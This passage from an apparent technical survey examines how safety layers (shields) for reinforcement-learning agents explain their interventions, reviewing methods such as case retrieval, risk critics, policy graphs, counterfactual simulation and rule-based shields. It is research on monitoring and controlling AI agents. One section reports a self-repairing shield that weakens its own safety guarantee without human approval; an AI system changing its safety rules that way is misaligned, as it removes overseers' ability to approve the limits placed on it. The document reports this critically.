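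This measure also ignores the direction of a difference. In case A, the agent had a metre more room than the present agent, at the same speed, and still crashed. If having less room never makes it safer to keep going, A supports the block whatever the weights are. In case B, the agent was slower, so its escape is weak evidence that a faster one would escape. A better program would support a block with failures from states no more dangerous than the present one, and support an allowed action with successes from states at least as dangerous. Someone would have to specify which way the danger increases for each variable. That is easy for distance and speed but hard for the positions of several other cars.

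The number of cases matters too, because a single run can't show a probability. For example, a shield with a threshold of 0.075 blocks an action with a risk of 0.088. Ten independent runs of that action from the same state, continued as safely as possible, would include no accident about 40% of the time (0.912¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). But showing only the nearest failure makes a rare accident look typical. A program could show the failure together with the number of similar runs that went well.

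It takes far more past runs to support an "allowed" decision than to illustrate a "blocked" one. A single safe run is compatible with almost any risk, and ruling out an accident risk above 0.075 with 95% confidence would take 39 similar runs in a row without an accident.

Cases can also show where a decision would change. *iSee* (2024) describes using "nearest unlike neighbours", the most similar cases with a different result, to show the smallest changes that could alter an AI system's decision. For a shield, this could be the nearest state in which it allowed the agent to keep its speed. Showing that case next to a collision would give a person some idea of where the shield's decision changes, which a single case does not show.

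No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to retrieve past traces to explain a shield's decisions. The closest methods explain what an agent's policy does. They differ in whether they can show that a past case resembles the present one, caused the decision, or predicts the outcome. Retrieving cases by distance shows only that they resemble the present one under the chosen weights. Showing that a case caused the decision requires evidence that the decision depended on it, and showing that cases predict outcomes requires testing them on new runs.

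### A controller that decides by examples

*Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Accountable Offline Controller, which bases every decision on recorded examples. It is designed for settings such as hospitals, where a controller must learn from existing data without experimenting. Each record contains an observation, the history before it, an action and a score, such as the total reward that followed. The controller works in five steps.

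1. A neural network learns to predict the score from the rest of the record. Its last layer before the output turns each record into a point in an abstract space, chosen so that the predicted score is a simple linear function of the point's position.
2. For each new decision, the controller draws a number of candidate actions at random (100 generally worked well) and places each of them in the same space.
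3. For each candidate, it looks for a small group of records that encloses the candidate's point as tightly as possible. The point is then a weighted average of those records, with weights that add up to 1.
4. It averages the records' scores with the same weights. Three records with scores of 10, 8 and 2 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give the candidate a score of 7.8.
5. It discards candidates that lie too far from any such group and picks the one with the highest score among the rest.

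This avoids having to choose weights by hand, because the network learns from the data which differences matter for the score. But people can no longer check the distances themselves. Two records that are neighbours in the abstract space may look quite different to a nurse or a driver.

Sun and colleagues first tested the controller on a simulated pendulum whose dynamics varied between runs. With 100,000 recorded steps, it scored −1.39 on average, where values closer to zero are better. A controller that planned with a learned model scored −1.5, and one that relied on the single nearest neighbour scored −557. The fifth step was essential. In the experiment that varied it, keeping the half of the candidates with the closest support gave a score of −1.25, but keeping 90% of them gave −503. Distant examples made control much worse, and a program that explains a shield by past cases should likewise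 be able to report that it has no case close enough.

In a second test, the controller had to cross a maze using 1,000 recorded routes from four experts, none of whom had travelled from its starting point to its goal. The records behind each step showed which experts' routes it was combining. When Sun and colleagues duplicated or removed one expert's routes, the controller's preferred route shifted accordingly. They also tested a variant of the controller on the records of more than 6,000 hospital patients. It imitated clinicians' oxygen therapy decisions about as accurately as a neural network did.

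The records the controller can display can be said to cause its decision, because an action's score is the weighted average of the scores in those records. Other records also have an influence, since the network that selects the neighbours was trained on the whole dataset. The evidence that the displayed records predict the outcome is less direct. Sun and colleagues prove that the averaged score differs from the network's own prediction by at most a constant times the candidate's distance from its group of records. The proof doesn't cover the actual outcome, because the network's prediction may also be wrong.

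Sun and colleagues suggest adapting the score when safety constraints matter, although these three tests rewarded task performance or imitation. If the score were 1 for a record that ended in an accident and 0 otherwise, the weighted average would estimate risk. A shield could compare this estimate with ε and, when it blocked an action, show the accidents with the largest weights. This is only a possible design, but the shield's decisions would actually depend on the past cases it showed.

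### What an agent remembers

An older idea is to explain an agent's decisions using its own memory. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) used an agent that combines a neural network with a small memory. The memory stores states whose values the network estimates inaccurately, along with a separate value estimate for each. The agent takes a weighted average of the network's estimate and the memory's, giving the memory more weight when the stored state is closer to the current one.

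To produce an explanation, the trained agent performs one test run and logs every memory it uses, with its weight and the action taken. The program then keeps one entry per memory, from the moment when its weight was highest, and drops memories that contributed half of the estimate or less. This leaves a short list of key states and actions. Blakeman and Mareschal inspected such lists for two grid mazes and for a car that has to gather momentum to climb a hill. They also found that untrained agents learned faster when given the lists, but neither test shows whether the lists help people.

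The weights in this method are evidence that a memory affected how the agent evaluated a state, not just that the memory resembled it. But learning gradually moves each stored state towards new ones, so a memory may blend several situations rather than record a single past case. The number attached to it is an estimate of future reward, not the outcome of a particular run. If an operator asked about a blocked action, the method could not show them the crash that the memory came from.

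*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of episodic memory to explain what teams of agents do. It records which agent did what and when, and whether the episode ended in a win or a loss, but not the state. The program retrieves memories by time interval, averages the actions in each interval, keeps those that at least two agents took, and merges repetitions. For a team of four tanks in the video game StarCraft II, this gives a timetable: move away from the enemy, spread out, advance, then fire at enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in that order.

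Wai and colleagues tested the timetable by having the tanks follow it as a script. The tanks won 93.2% of their battles, compared with 93.7% under the trained policy. When the moves for spreading out were removed from the script, they won only 19.8%. The timetable is clearly enough to usually win this battle, but the battle varies little from one episode to the next. A fixed script would probably do much worse in a less predictable setting. The method also cannot explain why an action was right or wrong at a certain distance from an obstacle, because the memory contains no distances. Wai and colleagues leave adding such information to future work.

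They also ran a study with 31 participants, who watched ten recorded battles, first without explanations and then with them. The participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "The explanation given is clear and easy to follow". The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0. The study did not compare the explanations with another kind, and participants did not have to predict what the tanks would do or spot a mistake. The results therefore show that people liked the explanations, but not whether they understood the tanks any better.

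### Which experiences shaped a decision

Trajectory attribution tries to identify which training runs caused the agent to act as it does. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, describes a method that Deshmukh and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method turns each recorded run into a list of numbers, groups similar runs into clusters, retrains the agent without each cluster in turn, and attributes a decision to one of the clusters based on how the retrained agents differ. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to shorter segments of runs, because a long run may contain several distinct behaviours.

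Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, adapt the approach to agents with two competing goals, such as moving fast and saving energy. They record 25 episodes of a trained agent for each setting of its priorities, cut them into overlapping segments of 20 steps, and cluster the segments. They then train one new policy on all the segments and others with one cluster left out. For a simulated running robot that gave both goals equal priority, leaving out a cluster of short, slow hops raised the speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy-saving score from 2,129 to 1,813. This suggests that the hops save energy at the expense of speed, which matches what the segments look like. (The paper's discussion section states this result the wrong way round.)

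TREX shows what a behaviour contributes to a trade-off, but it doesn't trace a decision to the training runs that led to it. The segments come from the finished agent, not from its training, and Rajapakse and colleagues compare policies that imitate that agent. The imitation trained on all the segments scored 1,781 for speed, and the original agent scored 1,975, so some of the results may reflect the imitation rather than the agent.

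In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) get much closer to explaining individual decisions. Their simulated car stores the value of each action in each state in a table instead of a neural network, and they log every update to the table during training. They can then replay the log without selected updates to find exactly how the table would have differed.

In one state, steering left and braking scored higher for the trained car than driving straight on with the throttle open. Irfan and colleagues used the replay to trace this to a single event in training episode 435, when driving straight on in the same state had taken the car off the road. "Left and brake" was ahead of "straight on" by 6.14 points with that event in the log, but behind by 1.49 without it. When they kept the event but deleted its penalty, "left and brake" stayed ahead by 0.48, so the penalty accounted for most of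 the effect.

They examined 47 such decisions. Each came shortly before a failure by a car trained without the bad experiences or without their penalties. In 46 of them, removing or neutralizing a small group of bad experiences made the trained car choose the failing car's action, and the median group contained only one experience. Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice. This is strong evidence that the identified experiences caused the trained car's choices, but it has limits. Many of those choices were near ties, so a small change could reverse them. The car also rarely reached these states when it drove by itself. The study involved neither a shield nor human participants.

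Even an exact replay shows only what the car would have learned from the same log with one crash removed. It doesn't show what the car would have learned if the crash had never happened, because the car would then have explored differently and produced a different log. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the general point that these two counterfactuals are the same when the data are fixed but differ when a learner's actions affect its future data.

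Neural networks make attribution harder because one update affects the values of many states at once, so researchers have to estimate the influence of an experience. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) estimates it for agents that learn while they act, but only within one round of training. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the idea to influence across several rounds.

A past experience can cause a decision without being good evidence for it. After a single unlucky skid, for example, an agent may avoid an action that is usually safe. Attribution would correctly identify the skid as the cause, but a person who took the skid as evidence of danger would be misled. The attribution is useful to a developer because it identifies a decision based on very little data. An operator deciding whether to override the agent needs to know how often the action goes wrong.

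### A blocked action leaves no outcome

Safety layers create a further difficulty for all of these methods. When a shield blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have led to, so the log contains no failure to retrieve, and more effective shields leave fewer failures overall.

*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports tests of an undertrained policy in four simulated traffic scenarios. The policy caused 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions on average without the safety filter, and none with it. A store built from the filtered runs would therefore contain no collisions that could help explain why the filter intervened.

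A log of past runs can also mislead. Suppose a shield blocks "keep speed" whenever the obstacle is less than 5 m away. The log then contains that action only at distances of 5 m or more, and nearly all of those runs ended well. If the shield blocks the action at 4 m, the nearest case with the same action is a safe run at 5 m, which looks like a reason to allow it. Logging the proposed action with only the final outcome would be worse, because the entry "keep speed, no collision" would make the blocked action look safe when the shield had replaced it with braking. The log should record the proposed action, the executed action and the outcome separately, and mark the outcome of a blocked proposal as unknown.

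Attribution has the same gap. If a shield had kept Irfan and colleagues' car on the road in episode 435, there would have been no crash to trace the later decision to. The car might never have learned to avoid driving straight on there, and the shield would have had to keep blocking that action.

A shield with a threshold above 0 lets some accidents happen, but these follow actions it allowed, so examples of blocked actions leading to accidents have to come from elsewhere. One source is runs without the safety layer, recorded either before it was installed or in a simulator with it switched off. In those runs, however, a later mistake by the agent may cause the crash. The shield's risk figure leaves such mistakes out, so these runs will tend to make the blocked action look more dangerous than the shield calculated. A fairer test would switch the layer off for one step, let the agent take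 the blocked action, and then follow the safest policy. This is easy in a simulator but could damage a real robot.

A developer with a good simulator can also run it from the agent's present state instead of searching for a similar one, much as an execution tree does with a world model. Then there are no weights to choose, and the main remaining advantage of stored cases is that looking them up may be faster. Retrieval is more useful when there is no good simulator but there are records of real accidents from before the safety layer was installed. In either case, the developer should tell the person whether the crash on the screen was real or simulated, and whether the safety layer was on.

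Shields that learn from data also lack the outcomes of the actions they block. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that keeps adapting to newly generated data. According to the paper, the agent must also explore beyond the actions the shield allows, which forces a trade-off between safety and exploration. This exploration would also produce the failures needed to explain a decision by past cases, but each would be an accident the shield could have prevented.

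## How is an intervention explained when risk is only estimated from experience?

A robot that moves freely across a floor has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so no table can list them all. Usually, nobody knows the exact probability that an action leads to a given next state either. A safety layer can still work if it estimates risk from experience. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual parts of a safety filter: a monitor that scores the safety of a state or action, a fallback policy, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. A person may need to know about all three to understand an intervention.

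*xSRL* (2025) is the most fully developed method for explaining such a layer. It estimates the reward and safety cost that will follow an action, summarizes the agent's behaviour in a graph, and uses the cost estimate to run a shield. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues tested it on simulated agents that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

### Two critics

A critic is a learned function that estimates what will follow from an action. The task critic, Q_task, estimates future reward. The risk critic, Q_risk, estimates future safety cost:

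Q_risk(s, a) = expected value of c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …

Here c₀ is the safety cost of taking action a in state s, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the next two steps, and γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less.

The agent's policy stays fixed while the critics learn. The method needs no access to the policy's internals, only recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a cost and the next state. For each step, the program compares the critic's estimate with a target, which is the observed cost plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state and action. If γ is 0.9, the estimate is 0.30, the cost is 0 and the next estimate is 0.50, then the target is 0.45, so the program raises the first estimate slightly. (The training formula printed in the paper omits the cost and the discount, presumably by mistake, since a critic that gave every action the same value would satisfy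 it.) Many learning algorithms already produce a task critic, so often only the risk critic has to be added.

Shefin and colleagues describe Q_risk as estimating a probability, which is true only if a collision counts as 1 and ends the run, and γ is 1. With γ at 0.9, a certain collision ten steps from now has a value of about 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of a collision now. Displaying this number as a percentage would mislead people.

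Q_risk also estimates the risk if the agent continues with its own policy after the action, with no shield to correct it. The risk formula of Rieder and colleagues gives the risk if the agent takes the safest available actions instead, and the two results can be very different. In the earlier worked example, the car brakes four positions from the obstacle. If it brakes again after a slide, the risk is 0.01, as before. If its policy is to keep its speed, every slide ends in a crash, and the risk is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.075, a shield would allow braking at a risk of 0.01 but block it at 0.1.

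The gap is even wider for an agent that never brakes. With γ at 0.9 and a cost of 1 for a crash, the estimate for "keep speed" would exceed 0.075 from as far as 50 positions away, whereas the exact shield blocks the action only from four positions away. A high estimate can therefore mean that the action is dangerous or that the agent is a bad driver. The estimate doesn't show which, and a developer would want to know because only a bad driver needs retraining.

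### The policy graph

A pair of numbers for one moment gives little indication of where the agent is heading, so xSRL also uses a graph. The graph comes from *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method designed for people with little knowledge of machine learning. CAPS builds the graph in four steps.

1. Record up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, and ask the user for predicates such as "the car is moving fast".
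2. Group the recorded steps into clusters that are similar in state, action and expected reward. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph, called an abstract state.
3. Draw arrows, called edges, between the nodes. Each edge carries an action and a transition probability, which is estimated from the share of a cluster's recorded steps that led to the next cluster.
4. Label each node with the predicates that hold in most of its states.

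The clustering program trains a decision tree to separate the recorded steps from artificial ones spread evenly across the space of possible steps. Cutting the tree higher up gives fewer, larger clusters. CAPS picks the cut that minimizes the sum of three penalties: for inaccurate value estimates, for clusters in which the agent takes many different actions, and for the number of clusters.

In one test environment, a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The CAPS graph shows the car rocking back and forth at the bottom until it is high on the left slope, where it stops accelerating and gravity carries it to the goal. Most people wouldn't guess this strategy. McCalmon and colleagues showed people a picture of the car with one of three kinds of graph and asked which node matched the picture and what the car would do next. With the CAPS graph, 70% of answers got both parts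 right, compared with 16% for the better of the other two. The paper's main figures, 80% and 10%, cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest. The other two kinds of graph had no verbal labels, so much of the advantage may come from the words.

These labels are looser than the rules in the decision trees of Rieder and colleagues. A predicate appears in a cluster's label if the share of states that satisfy it exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.7, a cluster of 20 states in which 15 are "close to the wall" gets that label, although it is false for the other five. CAPS joins predicates with "or" when they exclude each other or aren't strongly correlated, so one label may cover a pole-balancing cart that is moving left or right, on the left or in the middle. Saulières describes graphs that group states by predicate instead, so all states that satisfy the same predicates form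 one node. Those labels are exact, but states that differ only in ways no predicate describes always share a node.

CAPS also highlights "critical" nodes, the 10% of nodes where the agent is most certain of its action. Rieder and colleagues instead use "critical" for states where a shield blocks some actions and allows others. The agent's certainty doesn't show how dangerous a state is, since it may be very certain in a harmless state and uncertain in a dangerous one.

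In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) estimated an agent's risk of failing if it acted differently. They forced the agent to take a different action in a critical node of the policy graph, let it continue with its own policy, and recorded how long it took and how likely it was to fail. A neural network trained on about 100,000 samples estimated the probability of failure, which the program then averaged over each node. Failure means failing the task, possibly just by taking too long, so a node with a high failure probability isn't necessarily dangerous. In their user study, at least 68.2% of participants became more confident that they understood the agent after asking three "what if" questions, but this doesn't show that they understood it better.

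### What an average hides

xSRL attaches both critics' values to the nodes of the graph. For each cluster, it averages the values over all the states in it, and also over the actions that the policy might take there.

Suppose a cluster labelled "close to the wall" contains ten states. The estimated risk of the agent's action is 0.1 in seven of them and 0.5 in the other three. The graph shows the average, 0.22. A cluster whose ten states all had a risk of 0.22 would look the same, although none of them would be as dangerous as those three. Averaging over actions hides more of the risk. If the agent takes a harmless action nine times out of ten and a very risky one once, the risky action has only a tenth of the weight in the average. A person asking why the shield blocked it would see a figure that mostly reflects the harmless action.

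The clusters could suit this purpose better if the program also grouped states by risk. CAPS groups them by expected reward because it was designed to explain a policy, and xSRL adds the risk values afterwards.

### The learned shield and its labels

The shield in xSRL replaces the agent's action with one from a separate safety policy if Q_risk(s, a) exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to suit the environment, and Shefin and colleagues suggest choosing it by testing several values. Their preferred safety policy learned to behave as differently as possible from an adversarial policy trained to cause safety violations.

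The shield decides using the same risk estimate that the explanation displays, so "estimated risk 0.5, limit 0.3" accurately states why it intervened, even if the critic was wrong and the action was harmless. Like a figure from an exact shield's table, the explanation doesn't identify the hazard. It also doesn't justify the safety policy's replacement action. The shield never checks that action against the threshold, so people have to trust that it is safer.

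The program labels each edge in the graph a "task decision" if the agent's own policy chose the action and a "safety decision" if the safety policy did. Since a cluster contains many decisions, the program uses the label that applies to most of them.

In the example above, let the shield's threshold be 0.3:

| States in the cluster | Estimated risk of the agent's action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
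| 7 | 0.1 | the agent's policy |
| 3 | 0.5 | the safety policy |
| **What the graph shows** | **0.22** | **"task decision"** |

The shield intervenes in three out of ten states near the wall, but the below-threshold average and the "task" label both suggest that it does not intervene there. Someone who had just watched the robot swerve near the wall would conclude from the graph that the agent chose to swerve.

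As the paper describes it, the count covers all the decisions in a cluster, so an edge for swerving could be labeled a "task decision" even if only the safety policy ever swerved there. Counting each edge separately would correct this, but when both policies chose the same action, the edge's label would still show only the policy that chose it more often. In tests by Shefin and colleagues, the graph identified the responsible policy in 59.2% of decisions for one agent and 94.7% for another.

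Most of this loss is avoidable. Whether the shield has intervened is known at every step, so a program could write "safety policy: 3 of 10" on the graph and, for a single intervention, report what happened at that step instead of what happened in the majority of cases. The graph would then show, as background, what usually happens near the wall and where the agent tends to go next. Shefin and colleagues also use the graph to look for weaknesses, by forcing harmful actions in the riskiest clusters and comparing the graphs before and after.

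### What would have happened instead?

An older approach answers a person's "why not?" by simulating the alternative. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, used an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A person might ask why it goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The program turns the suggested route into a second policy by adding a bonus to the value of the suggested actions:

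Q_foil(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + Q_bonus(s, a)

The bonus is just large enough to make the agent prefer those actions. It fades as the agent moves away from its present state, and the agent then returns to its learned behaviour. The program simulates both policies for a number of steps, translates the results into concepts such as "in the forest" or "in a trap", and reports the consequences that occur under only one policy. It needs a classifier for each concept and a model of how actions change the state, which it can learn from data.

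For a blocked action, nobody would have to suggest the alternative, because the agent has already proposed it. But one of the paper's shortcuts, simulating only the most probable course of events when chance is involved, would cause trouble. In the car example, "keep speed" at distance 4 has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a crash, so in the most probable future the car brakes in time. The explanation would then leave out the possible crash that led to the block. The paper also mentions keeping the full range of possible futures, which a shield would need.

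In a pilot study with 82 participants, van der Waa and colleagues found that people preferred explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of single actions. They suggest that single actions may have seemed too obvious to need explaining in the study's simple grid. A shield's interventions are usually less obvious, so this preference may not apply to shields.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a learned world model to explain an agent's unexpected actions. It shows how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to do what the user wanted.

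*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) deals with actions that are quantities, such as a dose of insulin. The method searches for a sequence of actions that earns more reward than the recorded one but differs from it as little as possible. It adds up the relative changes in each action, so lowering a dose from 0.5 to 0.4 units adds about 0.2 to the total. In one simulated hour of diabetes treatment, the recorded doses earned a reward of 12.8, and an alternative with a total change of 1.13 earned 13.7. The method doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but it has to try many alternatives in a simulator.

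A user can also require a fixed response in certain states, such as 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. This resembles a simple safety layer, but the method applies the rule without explaining it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) says that counterfactual methods for such agents have so far been limited to simplified environments like grid worlds and Atari games. The diabetes simulator is a partial exception.

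### A language model explains the mistake

*Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) addresses safety violations directly, but its method needs an exact world model. A verification program follows the trained policy through this model, computes the probability of each kind of violation, and finds the states in which the policy's next action can cause one. A language model is given a description of the environment, the state and the action, then explains what went wrong and suggests another action. The verification program then recomputes the probabilities with the suggested actions in place.

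The test used a simulated cleaning robot and GPT-4 Turbo. The language model's suggestions lowered the robot's probability of running out of energy from 0.603 to 0.406, while taking the policy's second choice in those states raised it to 0.660. For the other three violations, which started with probabilities of about 0.02, the second choice worked as well as the suggestions. The results depended heavily on the prompt. A description written specifically for the energy problem lowered the probability of running out to 0.265, but giving the language model the world model's code instead of a description made one violation more likely than it was originally.

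Gross and Spieker judged about three quarters of the first 44 explanations for the energy problem to be correct, and acknowledge that this judgement may be subjective. The verification program can check whether a new action lowers the risk, but not whether the stated reason is true, so a good correction may come with a false explanation. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and a current model might give better corrections and explanations. Even with a better model, the method would only repair mistakes one step before a violation. A robot with an almost empty battery may have made its real mistake much earlier, when it passed the charger.

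Later papers in the same line of research, including *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) and *COOL-MC* (2026), also combine verification with explanations of the policy.

### Which methods reach the safety layer?

| Method | What it needs | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| *xSRL* | recorded runs with safety costs, predicates, a separate safety policy for the edge labels | the agent's policy and the learned shield together |
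| McCalmon and colleagues | up to 500 recorded steps, value estimates, predicates | the policy |
| van der Waa and colleagues | a given or learned transition model, concept classifiers, an alternative to compare | the policy |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* | a learned world model, the action the user expected | the policy |
| Dong and colleagues | a simulator and a reward function | how recorded behaviour could have earned more reward |
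| Gross and Spieker | an exact world model, a safety requirement, a language model | the policy's mistakes just before a violation |

Only xSRL's explanations cover a shield. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the shield "a sort of black box" from the user's perspective. It proposes, as future work, adding a language model to explain decisions in terms of what the environment might do next.

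Dong and colleagues search for the smallest change that earns more reward. For a learned shield, a program could instead search for the smallest change that brings Q_risk below the threshold. It might find that the shield would have allowed the same turn at two thirds of the speed. An operator could use that more easily than a risk of 0.5, and the program could check it by running the shield on the slower turn. The explanation would still depend on the critic being right about the slower turn, which the agent may seldom have tried.

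## Can a safety layer be built from rules that people can read?

The decision trees of Rieder and colleagues restate a shield that has already been computed. A designer can instead start with readable rules and use them to block actions. The rule that blocks an action is then also the explanation, so the two cannot differ. The explanation may still be of little use if people don't understand the rule or if other factors contributed to the decision.

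### Rules mined from the agent's own behaviour

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIBLE, a method that extracts rules from a trained policy, extends them to similar situations and enforces them while the agent runs. The rules are meant to increase reward, not safety, but they block some actions and force others much as a safety layer does.

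The main example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the agent moves through a maze, eats pellets and avoids ghosts. LEGIBLE works in three steps.

1. **Mine rules.** The program records 600 episodes and looks for conditions that predict the agent's choices. A positive rule describes when the agent takes an action. A negative rule describes when it avoids one, meaning that the agent expects less reward from that action than from any other. One negative rule is that the agent does not go north if there is a wall to the north. The program keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply at least 1% of the time.
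2. **Generalize them.** A person supplies knowledge about the environment, for example that directions in the maze are interchangeable. The program then turns the wall rule by 90° at a time to get the same rule for east, south and west. In driving tasks, it extends a rule about one nearby car to other cars, and a rule about moving left to moving right.
3. **Enforce them.** At each step, the program finds the rules whose conditions hold. If the positive rules prescribe exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the program removes the actions that negative rules exclude and picks the remaining one from which the agent expects the most reward.

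The second step matters because a neural network may learn to avoid walls to the north but still steer the agent into walls to the east. Tappler and colleagues count it as a weakness in the policy if enforcing the generalized rules significantly raises the agent's reward. They tested six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Depending on the environment, 5% to 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness.

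They then combined the rule sets that helped. In the smallest Pac-Man level, this raised the average reward from 1,024 to 1,269, whereas training the agent for twice as long left it at 1,018. In a fast highway task, the reward rose from 48 to 194, compared with 74 after longer training. At an intersection, the rules raised the reward only from 11.5 to 12.7.

A rule that raises reward isn't necessarily a good explanation. In three of the five driving tasks, randomly generated rules revealed more weaknesses than the generalized ones did. Enforcing a rule can evidently improve driving even when its conditions have no sensible connection to the action.

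Some rules are also harder to read than others. The wall rule has one condition, but another rule from the largest Pac-Man level has six, each about one of the 117 numbers that describe the state. Someone has to translate its raw conditions, such as "feature 88 is 0". When a negative rule blocks an action, the policy's own value estimates determine the replacement, so there is a readable reason for the block but not for the new action.

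LEGIBLE would have to select rules differently to work as a safety layer. An action may rank last because it earns little reward rather than because it is dangerous, and an unsafe policy would produce unsafe rules. Selecting rules by the accidents they prevent would address this, but Tappler and colleagues did not try it or test whether people understand the rules.

### Rules about what must happen when

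LEGIBLE's rules concern a single moment, but many safety requirements concern the order of events. Temporal logic can express these because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next" to ordinary logic. Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, give the example of a drone that must change its route whenever it detects an obstacle:

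G(obstacle → X reroute)

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and X means "at the next time step".

Their method, Rule Status Assessment, reports whether such a rule is active, satisfied, inactive or violated at each step of a run. For example, if the rule is "eventually open the door" and the door opens at step 9, the rule is active from the start, satisfied at step 9 and inactive afterwards. If the door never opens, the rule counts as violated at every step.

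The status at one step can therefore depend on what happens later, so the method needs the complete run. A live monitor could report a broken "always" rule immediately, but it couldn't confirm that an "eventually" rule had failed until the run ended.

Brindise and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest. Their rule required an agent that had reached the key to eventually open the door. After 20 rounds of training, the agent reached the key and opened the door in one of 25 recorded runs. After 40 rounds, it did so in 11 of 25. The reward curve showed that the agent was improving, but not which part of the task it had learned.

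Rule Status Assessment observes the agent but doesn't block its actions. It can show a developer which requirement the agent broke and which part of that requirement failed, but not why the policy chose the action that broke it.

### When the rules themselves change

A shield built from temporal rules relies on assumptions about its environment, and these can turn out to be wrong. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that rewrites its rules when this happens. Their example is a pump in a mine, with two guarantees that the shield must enforce and two assumptions about the mine:

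- **Guarantee 1:** if the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- **Guarantee 2:** if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- **Assumption 1:** once the pump has run for two steps, the water is no longer high.
- **Assumption 2:** high water and methane never occur together.

If high water and methane occur together, the rules require the pump to be both on and off. The system then repairs the rules in four steps.

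1. A checker detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program loosens the assumptions until they fit what happened. In this case, it can simply drop Assumption 2.
3. A second program checks whether a shield can still enforce both guarantees. If not, it produces a counterexample, which shows how the environment could force a violation.
4. The learning program uses the counterexample to loosen a guarantee, and the system builds a new shield.

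In the mine, Guarantee 1 becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs at the next step". An engineer can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The broken assumption and the counterexample show why a change was needed.

The rules do not show why the system loosened Guarantee 1 and not Guarantee 2. Loosening Guarantee 2, so that the pump could run in methane when the water is high, would also have resolved the contradiction. Georgescu and colleagues kept Guarantee 2 because they consider an explosion the greater danger. An engineer who read only the new rule would learn that the shield now allows high water during a methane leak, but not why they considered this acceptable. The system also makes the change without human approval, so the weaker rule may already be in force when the engineer reads it.

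To test the method, Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided, and then moved them to one where they could:

| Controller | Average reward in the second mine | Runs that met the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield with both original guarantees | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, self-repairing shield | −765 | 100% |
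| Fixed controller with the repaired rules, no learning | −1,018 | 100% |

The self-repairing shield earned slightly less reward than the fixed shield. Its perfect score was measured against the repaired guarantees, however, so high water during a methane leak doesn't count as a failure.

The second test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The shield relied on the assumption that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen, but the submarine started using two once its supply fell to 48 units. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode with a fixed shield and in none with the self-repairing shield. The agent's score still fell from 225 in training to 59. The repaired assumption, that each step uses one or two units, was correct, but an engineer could not tell from it that the rate had doubled.

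Seaquest also shows that a readable rule may not explain a particular block. The rule "never run out of oxygen" is easy to understand, but the shield has to intervene long before the tank is empty. The submarine rises four units of depth per step, so from a depth of 80 it needs 20 steps to surface. The tank holds at most 64 units of oxygen, and the ascent uses 20 at the original rate or 40 at the doubled rate, so the shield might block a dive while the tank is more than half full. To understand why, a person needs the calculation as well as the rule, much as they need an execution tree to see the danger behind a probabilistic shield's block.

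The rules in the paper's main text are also simpler than the ones the shield uses, which represent the oxygen level with seven yes-or-no variables. Georgescu and colleagues describe the changes as human-readable explanations, but they did not test the explanations on people. Their experiments measured reward, compliance and how often the shield overrode the agent.

### Written policies for language-model agents

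Agents built on language models act by calling tools, such as a program that cancels a booking or makes a payment. A safety layer for these agents is usually called a guardrail. Many companies already have written policies for such actions, so a guardrail can cite the policy when it blocks a call. Guardrails differ in whether the cited rule caused the block.

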